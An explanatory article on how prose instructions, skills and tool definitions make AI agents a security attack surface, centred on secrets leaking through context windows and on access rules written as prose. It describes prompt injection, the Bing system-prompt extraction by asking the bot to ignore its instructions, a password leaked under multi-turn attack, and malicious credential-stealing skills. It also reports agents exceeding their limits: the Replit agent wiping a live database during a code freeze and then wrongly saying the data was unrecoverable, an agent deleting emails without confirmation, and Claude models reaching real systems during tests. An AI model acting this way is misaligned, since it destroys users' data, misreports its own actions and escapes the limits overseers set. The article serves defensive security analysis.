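# Natural-language instructions to AI agents as a security attack surface

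## How an agent turns written instructions into actions

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program calls in a loop, and the program carries out the actions the model specifies. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and customer-service systems that look up orders and pay refunds. Developers steer agents largely through instructions in ordinary language. A company that wants its agent to refund only some customers, or to keep a password out of its replies, will often write that rule into the text the model receives.

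Program code used to determine a system's actions, and security engineers have decades of practice examining code. A prose instruction can cause an agent to leak a password or send a refund to the wrong person even when every line of the surrounding software is correct. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can get at it. An agent's attack surface includes its written instructions and any other text that reaches the model with them.

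### The agent loop

"The model never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The running falls to the agent program, the conventional software around the model, which goes through the same cycle again and again:

1. The agent program assembles the context window, meaning all the text the model reads at one step: instructions, conversation, files and the results of earlier actions.
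2. It sends this text to the model, usually on the provider's servers. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as send an email or run a command.
3. If a tool call comes back, the agent program executes it. The program can also check the call against fixed rules at this point and refuse it.
4. The program appends the result to the context window and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message.

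The model receives a tool's description and its result, but never its code. A few tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers. The developer's program usually receives the record of a call to one of these tools only after the call has finished, when it is too late to stop it.

Nothing carries over from one model call to the next unless it is sent again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, therefore resends the entire conversation at every step, with new text at the end. The total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a password that enters the context window early may cross the network hundreds of times. When the conversation outgrows the window, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. Part of that substitute is encrypted,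 so the user cannot easily tell whether it still contains the password.

### Who writes the instructions

| Kind of instruction | Who writes it | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions before the conversation | The agent's developer; the model's provider may add its own | At the start, and again with every request |
| User message | The end user | When the user sends it |
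| Tool definition: a tool's name, description and input format | The developer, the provider, or an outside party that offers the tool | Usually at the start, before the conversation |
| Skill: a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task | Anyone, including strangers who publish skills online | Name and description at the start, the rest when a task calls for it |
| Project file: notes on how to work in one project | The project's team, or a company's IT department | At the start; files in subfolders when the agent reads there |
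| Memory: notes that carry over between sessions | The model, through its file-writing tools | At the start, up to a size limit |

The end user typed only one of these. Much of the rest is hidden context, text that the developer does not intend the user to see, such as system prompts, tool definitions and retrieved policies.

Practice differs by product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, project files are named CLAUDE.md, and by Anthropic's newer account the agent can also read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* adds that the memory notes are plain text files on the user's machine, and that the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index load into every session. Something the model reads in one session can therefore return in a later one as a note to follow.

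Many tool definitions come from outside parties. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. An MCP server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a prose description and an input format. The agent program passes this list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server.

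Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), allows a server to change its list of tools over time. It also treats tool descriptions as somewhere to put operating rules. For example, it suggests that a shopping-basket tool's description state when baskets expire, so that the model has this information before it creates one.

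Agents load skills in stages, mainly to save space in the context window. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for handling PDF files. At startup, the agent program puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt. When a user asks for help with a PDF form, the model matches the request to the description and calls a tool to read the skill's main file, SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one about filling in forms, which the model reads only if the task requires it. The skill also contains a script that extracts the form's fields, and the agent can run it without loading the script or the PDF into the context window. The model therefore relies on a one-line description to decide whether to read the rest of a skill, and a reviewer who inspects the context window at startup will not see the instructions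 in SKILL.md or the files it refers to.

### One key, step by step

A secret is a value that gives access to anyone who has it, such as an API key, a password, a token or a card number. An API key is a string of characters that an online service accepts as proof that a request comes from a particular account, so anyone who copies the string can use the account.

Suppose a software team has a skill that announces new releases in the team's chat channel. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to read the chat service's API key from a configuration file and then "use this key in the header" of the request that posts the message. (The header is the part of a web request that holds information about the sender.) A developer asks the agent to announce version 2.0.

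| Step | What happens | Where the key newly exists |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The team saves the key | Configuration file on disk |
| 1 | The agent program sends the developer's request with the skill's name and description; the model returns a call to read SKILL.md | Nowhere new |
| 2 | The agent program sends the text of SKILL.md; the model returns a call to read the configuration file, and the program reads it | The agent program's working memory |
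| 3 | The agent program sends the file's contents; the model returns a command with the key written into it | The context window, the provider's servers, the text of the tool call |
| 4 | The agent program runs the command, which posts the message | The running command, the request header, the chat service's servers |
| 5 | The agent program sends the whole conversation again with the chat service's reply; the model reports success | A second place in the context window, since the command is now there too; a third if the reply or an error message repeats the header |
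| After | The agent program saves the session | The session record on disk, and a memory note if the model copied the key into one |

Posting the message requires the key only in the configuration file and in the request to the chat service. The other copies exist because the key passed through the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a tool call as having an identifier, a tool name and an input, and here the key would appear in the input as plain text.

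These copies can survive a restart. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026), Codex stores conversations in a database on disk, and users can resume or duplicate them. What the provider keeps depends on the contract. By Bolin's account, OpenAI does not keep the data of customers who have its Zero Data Retention arrangement. If the developer continues the conversation after step 5, every further request includes both copies of the key until Codex shortens the conversation.

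A different skill could do the same job with fewer copies of the key by including a script that fetches the key itself, so that the model writes only the message and the instruction to run the script. The key can still reach the context window if the script prints it, because agent programs commonly feed a script's printed output back to the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that printed debugging output was the most common fault in the leaking skills they studied.

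The agent in this example could open the configuration file because it ran on the developer's machine with the developer's rights, even though nobody had given the skill permission to read that key. Chen and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning that a component automatically holds all the permissions of the process or user that runs it. Some agent programs set limits. Codex has a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command may reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own command-running tool. Tools from MCP servers need their own restrictions.

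### Sentences that do the work of code

A security-relevant instruction is prose that determines how an agent handles a secret, who may see what, or when the agent may use a tool. For example, "Use this key in the header" does the job of a line of code in a conventional program that copies a value into a field of the request. "Refund only verified customers" corresponds to code that looks up the customer's record and calls the refund function only if the "verified" field is true. Deleting either sentence changes how the agent behaves, just as deleting a line of code changes how a program behaves.

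A computer evaluates the conditional the same way every time. A language model uses everything in the context window to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program that runs the model builds the tool call by picking tokens according to those probabilities. The refund rule makes the right call more likely, and a well-written rule may make it very likely, but the wrong call is still possible. A rule that holds in 999 cases out of 1,000 would fail about ten times in 10,000 refund requests, even if every customer were honest. A dishonest customer can keep rephrasing the request until it works.

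Even if the model always picked the most likely token, the sentence would not work like code. The model would give the same answer to the same context window, but an agent's context window is rarely the same twice, and a small change elsewhere in the text can change the answer. And while "verified" in code names a database field, the model has to infer the word's meaning from the text in its context window, which may include the customer's own statement that somebody has already verified the account.

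Anthropic's guidance on project files describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. If two rules conflict, the model may follow either one. It may also follow instructions less closely when a file exceeds 200 lines, whereas a program's length does not affect how reliably each line runs. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic directs developers to settings and hooks. A hook is a command that the agent program itself runs at a fixed moment, such as before each tool call, and it can block the call regardless of the model's output.

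The same guidance nonetheless suggests putting security policies and compliance requirements in company-wide instruction files. Anthropic reduces this tension by assigning the blocking of tools and file paths to settings, and only "reminders" about data handling to the instruction file. But a company that writes its data-handling rule only in the instruction file may believe the rule is enforced when it is just a reminder.

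Prose instructions are useful because they cover cases their author did not foresee and can express policies, such as "be generous with long-standing customers", that have no obvious translation into code. The refund rule for verified customers is straightforward to write as code, so it is a poor candidate for prose alone.

### Labels without a boundary

Because many parties write into one context window, providers label the text by source. Bolin explains that each item of the initial prompt in OpenAI's interface has a role, and the roles rank in the order system, developer, user, assistant. Developers also use delimiters, which are tags or marks that show where a quoted document begins and ends.

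An operating system refuses to open a file for a program that lacks permission. No comparable mechanism stops a model from acting on a sentence with a low-ranking label, because the label and the sentence both arrive as tokens in one sequence. The model follows the ranking only to the extent that training has taught it to. OpenAI trains its models to follow a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation.

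*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. Without any tags, the probability was 83%. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text, it was again 85%, and the probability that the same passages were user text was only 2%.

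In the gardening conversation, style affected the model more than the label did. This is a single case, but the researchers saw the same pattern in other models, and the degree of confusion predicted which attacks would succeed. Models resist many crude attacks, but Ye and colleagues suspect this is largely because their training included similar ones, which would help little against a new attack.

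Even a model that respected every label would have trouble deciding which instructions to follow, because the labels are coarse. Claude Code and Codex both deliver project files under the user's label, although a colleague may have written them. In Anthropic's PDF example, the text of SKILL.md arrives as the result of a file-reading tool call, much as the text of a web page would. The model should follow the skill but not the web page, and the label doesn't distinguish them.

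Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. Direct injection comes through the user's message, as when a customer types something that makes the refund agent drop its rule. Indirect injection comes through content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and its victim is often the user, who typed nothing unusual. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Both attacks depend on software that joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. If the agent with the chat key had also read a hostile web page, the attacker's text and the key would have been in the same context window.

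## Instructions that make the model carry secrets

The chat key in the release skill spread to half a dozen places because one sentence told the agent to put it in a header. No attacker took part. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the history of such a key into five stages. Someone introduces it into the agent's text, and software copies it into conversation histories, logs and memory. Then an attack, or an ordinary model error, triggers disclosure or misuse. The key authorises an action, and it keeps working afterwards for anyone who holds a copy. An attacker has no necessary role before the third stage, and by then the copies exist. (Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, which makes a credential vault that aims to prevent the first two stages.)

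### How a secret reaches the model

Secrets can reach the model through tool definitions as well as skills. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes a developer whose assistant sends push notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer makes the key a required input of the tool. The model must then supply the key, so the developer also writes it into the system prompt. Each step is sensible given the one before, but every request to the model now contains the key.

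Some developers try to protect their keys by adding the key file's name to an ignore file, which tells a coding agent what not to open. Auth0, which sells login and access-control software, points out that this only stops the agent from reading the file on its own initiative. It doesn't protect a key that the developer's code has already inserted into the prompt.

A secret can also reach the model without any instruction that mentions it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed the programs running on a machine, each with its full command line. One command line contained an API key as a fallback value. The key went to the model's provider with the rest of the listing, although nobody had typed it or told the agent to look for it.

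### The copies and their readers

The provider's copy can last for weeks or years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes what business customers send through its API within 30 days, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise or the company needs the data longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. The company may keep consumers' data much longer. An older version of its *Data policies* set a five-year retention period for the accounts of people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and for any transcript that a user sent with a bug report.

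The user's own machine holds a second record. Anthropic warns that Claude Code saves whatever passes through its tools, including file contents and command output, in an unencrypted transcript on disk. By default, it deletes the transcript after 30 days.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched transcripts of 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent between April and October 2026. They found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. The human had typed only 44 of those records, and the rest were the agent's own messages (654) and the inputs to its tool calls (628). The search matched patterns, so many of the strings may have been harmless, but 208 of the matches were high-confidence. Those 208 came from just five distinct tokens, or about 42 matches per token. In these logs the agent did most of the copying once it had a secret, though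 one developer's logs can't show how common this is.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, also keeps transcripts. According to its documentation, any process or person with access to the disk can read them, and OpenClaw now always redacts logs and transcripts, with no setting to turn this off. OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that before version 2026.2.17 OpenClaw created transcript files with permissions that let other users of the same computer read them, including any secrets in tool output.

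If a memory note contains a key, every later session that loads the note sends the key to the provider again, even if the session has nothing to do with the key.

Finally, the model may put the secret in a reply, even after declining to share it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) is a benchmark in which one model attacks another over several turns. In one of its test conversations, a coding assistant's context window held a previous user's password. The attacking model asked for help testing a program that reads database addresses, a request an honest user could also have made. The assistant, an older Anthropic model called Claude Opus 4.6, first said it could not share another user's credentials. It then explained how to encode special characters in a password and used the real password as its example.

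These copies increase a secret's exposure even if nobody is looking for it, because each has its own readers and lifetime. Only one developer may be able to read the secret in the configuration file, but backup software and any colleague who receives the transcript can read it there, and operations staff and monitoring services can read it in a server log. As a rough illustration, if each of six copies had an independent 1% chance of reaching the wrong reader within a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 6%. A later software fault can also expose copies that were safe when the agent made them, as happened with the OpenClaw permissions.

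The owner has no practical way to recall copies of an exposed key. The dependable remedy is to revoke the key and issue a new one, but the owner has to know about the exposure first, and accidentally including a key in a context window raises no error.

### Snyk's scan of ClawHub

In February 2026, Snyk examined 3,984 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. According to its post *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), 283 of the skills (7.1%) exposed secrets by telling agents to mishandle them. The post promotes the security scanners that Snyk sells and recommends one as the remedy, so the definition behind that figure deserves a close look. But readers can judge the four skills that the post examines from the skills' own text.

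The skill moltyverse-email gives an agent a permanent email address. Its instructions tell the agent to save an API key to memory, use the key verbatim in request headers, and share its inbox's web address, which contains the key, with the user. An agent that follows these instructions correctly will print the key in the chat, and anyone the user forwards the link to will also get the key.

Web addresses are a poor place for secrets because servers routinely log them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a parallel fault in CoralOS, a platform for connecting agents, which puts each agent's secret into the path of a web address and logs requested addresses in its default configuration. The researchers took a live secret from the platform's logs 138 milliseconds after a session began, and the server accepted it. (That copy came from a different line of the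 log, where the agent's process had recorded its own settings.)

The skill buy-anything makes purchases on Amazon. It tells the agent to ask the user for a card number, expiry date and security code, and to write them into a command that sends them to Stripe, a payment company. Stripe returns a substitute value, which the agent uses to place the order. This exchange is designed so that a shop never has to handle the real number, and the skill's sample conversation includes the assurance that the "Buy Anything API never sees your card info". Even if that is true, the card details still go to the model's provider and into the session log. After the first purchase, the skill tells the agent to offer to save the full details to memory, including the security code. If the user accepts, the agent puts them into a new command for each later purchase.

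Snyk describes its cases as working skills, not malware. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, lists buy-anything as one of 49 likely malicious skills because it harvests full card details and makes purchases autonomously. The two descriptions differ over the skill author's intent, which can't be determined from the instructions alone, but the card number ends up in the same places whatever the intent.

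The skill prompt-log turns the session logs of several coding agents into readable transcripts. Its instructions have the agent run a script that copies the contents of a log file without removing secrets. By default, the transcript is saved in a folder inside the current project, where a developer could easily publish it with the rest of the code. The skill needs no secrets itself, but it can copy a key that an agent handled weeks earlier from a log few people would open into a document made for sharing.

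The prediction-markets-roarin skill has an agent register with a prediction service, which displays the agent's key only once. The skill instructs the agent to save the key immediately and add it to "your memory or config", but does not recommend a protected configuration file over memory. An agent that chooses memory writes the key into an unencrypted notes file, which is the kind of file that malicious skills search for, according to Snyk.

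Snyk inferred all four leaks from the instructions. It predicts, for example, that an agent with moltyverse-email will "likely" reveal its key if the user asks what it has just done, but its post includes no recorded session in which that happened. For three of the skills, little inference is needed, because the instructions tell the agent to write the secret into a message, command or note. The prediction about later disclosure is less certain.

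*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) explains how Snyk obtained the 7.1%. Snyk checked each skill using language models as judges, together with fixed rules, and flagged instructions to print secrets, write them into commands, store them insecurely or ask users to reveal them. The researchers rate such findings "high", one level below "critical", although the post calls them critical flaws. They state that manual review confirmed the flagged practices as genuine security concerns, but give no error rate for this check.

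The check is broad. In May 2026 it failed a skill for finding leaked secrets because the skill passes file contents through the model to a scanning tool, according to skills.sh's *secret-scanning* (2026). In February it failed a code-review skill because the skill tells the agent to quote evidence from code changes without telling it to mask any keys there, as skills.sh's *find-bugs* (2026) records. Both objections are correct because a secret could pass through the model, but the risk depends on what the agent happens to read, whereas moltyverse-email exposes its key whenever the agent follows the instructions. The 7.1% may include both kinds of risk.

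The 283 skills may also include malware. The same check flagged 63%, or about 48, of the 76 skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious. If those are among the 283, the post's description of the whole group as functional skills is too generous.

### What leaked when researchers ran the skills

Chen and colleagues studied both the wording of skills and what happened when an agent used them. On 12 February 2026, SkillsMP, another skill marketplace, had 170,226 current and past skills. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,022, filtered it for suspicious text and code, and ran the remaining 3,156 skills in a sandbox with fake keys. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They attributed 437 of these to negligent developers and classed the other 83 as malicious.

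A leak, in this study, means that a secret reaches a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated job. The 437 negligent skills had 1,371 separate issues:

| Where the secret was exposed | Example | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output or responses | A debugging statement prints a login token | 1,007 | 352 |
| The skill's own files | A key in the source code | 249 | 107 |
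| Inputs that other programs can see | A password in a command or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Leftover files | A private key in a temporary folder | 5 | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row. Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the issues in negligent skills (1,007 of 1,371). Chen and colleagues sometimes describe this as a share of all issues, but that total also includes 337 issues in malicious skills. The 1,007 issues are 59% of the full 1,708.

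Debug output dominates because developers habitually print values to check their code, and an agent program feeds the printed text back to the model. For example, a developer who wants to check that a login works adds a line that prints the token. In a conventional script, the token appears on the developer's screen and usually goes no further unless something records it. In an agent program, it also reaches the model provider and the session log. Chen and colleagues describe a skill for Google's office software that prints two tokens after login. One is a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens, so it can remain useful after the access token has expired.

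The paper's evidence on how often this happens without an attacker is less clear than its summary suggests. Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked secrets while running normally. But they also classify 237 of the 437 negligent skills as behaving normally in ordinary use and leaking when the sandbox fed them hostile text. Only the other 200 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. The figures may differ because the higher one counts any key that reaches printed output as exposed, whether or not a leak showed up in the ordinary runs. They also report that the remaining 54 of the 520 skills had keys in their files but leaked nothing at runtime, which is puzzling because a skill had to show some suspicious behaviour at runtime to reach the final review. It is safer to conclude that roughly half of the negligent skills leaked with no attacker present.

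### Keys that survive their removal

Keys in a skill's own files are a familiar problem, and deleting them from the original does not remove them from existing copies. Developers publish many skills as Git repositories, and other people make forks, which are independent copies that they can change and republish. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with keys in skill files, but the same keys remained in more than 50 forks. Someone who finds a key in a fork can still use it unless the developer has also revoked it.

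Coding assistants may have contributed. In 72% of the cases with keys in skill files, the project's change history mentioned an AI tool such as Copilot or Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tools spread insecure habits. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often the change histories of skills without exposed keys also mention AI tools. If the rate were 72% there too, the figure would not be evidence that the tools affect security.

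### Why 7.1% and 3.1% are different measurements

It would be tempting to conclude that ClawHub's skills are more than twice as leaky as SkillsMP's, but the two studies counted different things.

| | Snyk | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 3,984, the whole of ClawHub | 17,022, a tenth of SkillsMP |
| What counted | Instructions that make an agent handle secrets unsafely | A secret reaching a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs |
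| Test | Language models and fixed rules read the skill | Filters, sandbox runs with fake keys, then human review |
| Payment cards | Included | Not among the nine types of secret studied |
| Result | 283 skills (7.1%) | 520 skills (3.1%) |

The definition of a leak makes the largest difference. If a skill openly tells the agent to send a service's key to that service, Chen and colleagues can class it as benign because the transmission is both declared and necessary. Snyk can flag the same skill because the key passes through the model on the way. Chen and colleagues classed as benign 907 skills that their sandbox runs had marked as suspicious. Counting those skills would have raised their rate to 8.4%, above Snyk's. The ranking of the two marketplaces therefore depends on what counts as a leak, though 8.4% is not necessarily the better figure.

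The studies report similar rates of skills with keys in their files. Chen and colleagues found keys in 107 negligent skills, or 0.6% of their sample. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found them in 34 ClawHub skills and reported a rate of 0.7%. A second post by Snyk (2026), published on the same day, gives 10.9% for this category, which cannot be right if there were 34 such skills. The same table gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so a copying error is the likely cause.

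### Prose or code as the cause

Snyk's post treats the instruction itself as the fault, describing telling a model to handle a key as "an active exfiltration channel". Chen and colleagues report that prose and code together produced the leak in 397 of their 520 skills (76.3%), code alone in 107 (20.6%), and prose alone in 16 (3.1%). They reach a similar conclusion to Snyk's, taking the large combined group as evidence that natural language has become a means of attack.

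The figures support a weaker claim, that diagnosing the leaks in the combined group requires both prose and code. One of the paper's examples for this group is a malicious weather skill. Its description mentions only forecasts, but its script reads the user's credentials file and sends the contents to a stranger. The theft happens entirely in the script. An analyst needs the description to see that the behaviour is undeclared, but that does not mean the description caused the leak.

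The study's text filter searched the prose of each skill for a word such as "password" or "token" near a verb such as "send" or "store", and for phrases typical of manipulation. Only 309 skills passed this filter, but the combined group has 397 members, so at least 88 must have passed the code filter alone, with no passage about secrets that the text filter detected.

Printed output affected 352 of the 437 negligent skills, and it is the hardest leak to blame on prose instructions. The instructions contribute by leading the agent to run the script. But a change to code alone would stop the leak, either deleting the print statement or making the agent program mask tokens before it adds output to the context window.

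Ordinary code faults in the software around the skills also expose secrets. OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026) describes an OpenClaw function that reported the status of installed skills. Even if no model misread anything, the function could send secret values from the skills' settings to clients with read-only permission.

In the three Snyk cases with moltyverse-email, buy-anything and prediction-markets-roarin, the commands work as they should, but the secret spreads because the instructions tell the model to write it into a message, a command or a note. The repair has to begin with those instructions, for instance by having the agent call a script that fetches the key itself. Prompt-log, by contrast, belongs with the code faults, because its script could remove secrets but doesn't.

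Instructions may cause unnecessary copies of secrets more often than Chen and colleagues' figure of 3.1% for prose alone suggests, because their rules exclude much of the open, declared handling of keys that Snyk objects to. Their results show that nearly all leaks into channels a skill has no need to use involved faulty or malicious code.

Most leaked secrets still have nothing to do with agents' instructions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 (less than 0.1%) were in configuration files for MCP servers, and 2,117 of those were valid. But a survey of public files misses secrets that passed through context windows and private logs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about repository scanning in general, and notes that too few benchmarks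 measure leakage under realistic working conditions. To separate the effect of instructions from that of code, such a benchmark would have to run the same scripts under different instructions and count the copies of secrets each time.

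## Access rules and tool limits written as prose

Developers also use prose to decide which customer may see which order, which database an agent may change, and when the agent has to ask a person first. Security engineers call such decisions access control, and in an agent they may depend on one line of the system prompt.

### One rule, written twice

Suppose a shop has a customer-service agent with a tool that looks up orders. The developer can write "show users only their own records" in the system prompt or build that limit into the database query. Customer 4417 logs in and asks about an order that belongs to customer 5102.

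| Step | Rule in the system prompt | Rule in the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model reads the request | The rule is in the context window too | No rule is needed there |
| 2. The model returns a tool call | The call includes a customer number, which the model chooses | The call includes only an order number |
| 3. The agent program runs the query | It uses a database account that can read every order | It adds the condition "customer = 4417", taking the number from the login session |
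| 4. The database answers | It returns customer 5102's order | It returns nothing |
| 5. The model replies | It has to withhold what it has just read | It has nothing to withhold |

When the rule is written as prose, the model decides both whose order to look up and what to reveal. The other customer's address may already be in the context window when the model replies, and the model has to keep following the rule for the rest of the conversation. If the query enforces the rule instead, it returns an empty result for another customer's order, whatever the customer persuades the model to do.

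Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend the second design in guidance published in 2026. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they advise limiting the query to the user's own permissions and filtering the results before they reach the context window. An agent should not be able to retrieve a record that its user can't open through the normal application.

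Developers can easily take the customer number in step 3 from the wrong source. If they leave it as a field in the tool call and filter by that field, the query will look secure to a reviewer, but the model will still select the customer. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security nonprofit's widely used list of risks, describes a related mistake. A tool meant to read the current user's documents connects to the document store with a privileged account that can open everyone's.

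A rule moved into code can still be wrong, since a developer who writes ten queries can forget the condition in one of them. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for agents, reports that broken access control comes first in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for ordinary web applications. But a rule in code is much easier to test than one in prose. A tester can log in as customer 4417 and request customer 5102's order, and the result will be the same however a customer phrases the request. A test of the prose rule covers only the phrasings and conversations the tester tried.

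Other common rules have enforced versions too. ("Production" is the live system that customers use, as opposed to a copy for testing.)

| Written rule | Enforced version | What a misled model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Show users only their own records" | A query limited to the logged-in customer | Misdescribe that customer's own orders |
| "Never touch production" | A password that works only on the test database | Damage the test database |
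| "Ask before sending" | A mail tool that saves drafts, which the user sends | Write a bad draft |

### Talked round

A user's message can lead a model to break a rule in its context window. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to print its hidden instructions by asking it to ignore them. They included the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Microsoft later confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

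Current models resist that request far better, but a user who is refused can usually try again, as with the refund rule. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the odds. A service can lower them by blocking the account after ten suspicious requests.

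The person persuading the agent may not be an attacker. An employee in a hurry may believe that a manager has approved an exception and tell the agent so. If the system prompt allows exceptions "with a manager's approval" and the agent can't verify the approval, anyone who mentions one may get the exception.

### Read too narrowly or too broadly

The coding assistant described earlier refused to share another user's password, then used that password to illustrate special characters. It had applied the rule to the open request but not to its own example. The shop's rule leaves a similar gap. If a customer asks whether the neighbour's parcel is also late, the model can answer "yes, by two days" without showing anyone a record, but the answer still reveals that the neighbour has ordered something.

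An agent that reads the rule broadly leaks nothing, but it may refuse to discuss an order with the person who paid for it because the account is in a spouse's name. Staff who get enough complaints about this will loosen the wording, perhaps by more than they intend.

The best-known breach of a written rule is harder to classify. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

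The agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it after the event in the same way as any other text. The model may have interpreted the code freeze as not covering database commands, or it may have given the instruction too little weight. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases. An agent working on the development database can then misread a freeze without destroying live data.

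### Lost in a summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she confirmed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. By her account, the agent program compressed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction in the process. The agent started deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

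The compression had removed the rule, so a more obedient model would have had the same problem. A test on a small inbox could not have exposed it, because the conversation never grew long enough to need compressing. A rule in the system prompt is safer from compression than one the user types into the conversation, because the system prompt goes out with every request. A system prompt rule can still fail in the other ways.

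Yue's attempts to stop the agent were also written messages, sent from her phone, and they relied on the same model to follow them. Her emails would have been safe even without the instruction if her mail account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, or if the agent program had required confirmation before deleting. A cap of, say, ten deletions an hour would have limited the loss.

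### False about the environment

Some rules depend on a statement of fact. "You are working on the test database, so you may delete freely" is a reasonable instruction until somebody changes the connection settings to point to a live database. The model usually can't tell that this has happened, and if it follows the instruction correctly, it deletes real data.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems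 during testing* (2026) reports.

Here the same mistake disabled the barrier and made the instruction describing it misleading. The practical remedy is for the agent program to check the facts outside the model before a run starts. It can try to reach an outside address and stop if the connection succeeds, or compare the name of the connected database with a list of test databases.

### When users can read the rules

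An access rule in a system prompt also describes how the application makes decisions, and users may manage to read it, as Liu did. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models called this "System Prompt Leakage". The 2026 list calls it Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) and defines it much more broadly. According to Respan, the entry covers the "unauthorized extraction, inference, or reconstruction" of any hidden context, including the criteria the application uses to route a request.

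An attacker can learn a lot about an assistant without seeing any of its hidden instructions. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) lists questions an attacker might start with, such as what the assistant can do, which tools it has and which requests it refuses. An ordinary customer could ask any of these, but an attacker can use the combined answers to work out which tool to target and which wording to avoid. Meiri's employer, Akamai, studied more than 170 deployed assistants and found that an assistant could resist a direct request for sensitive information and still disclose its tools and limits. Akamai is also preparing to sell a detector for such probing. A detector will have trouble telling a curious customer from a patient attacker, since both want to know what the assistant is for.

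Meiri describes the category as having gained prominence. Its scope has grown, but its rank fell from seventh to eighth.

How much harm a disclosure does depends on what the text contains and what the application does with it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other risks, with a severity that runs from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from a company that trains developers in security, gives three examples:

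- A system prompt or tool definition contains an API key. Whoever extracts the text can use the key at once.
- A system prompt sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium agent. An attacker who learns the code poses as a premium customer.
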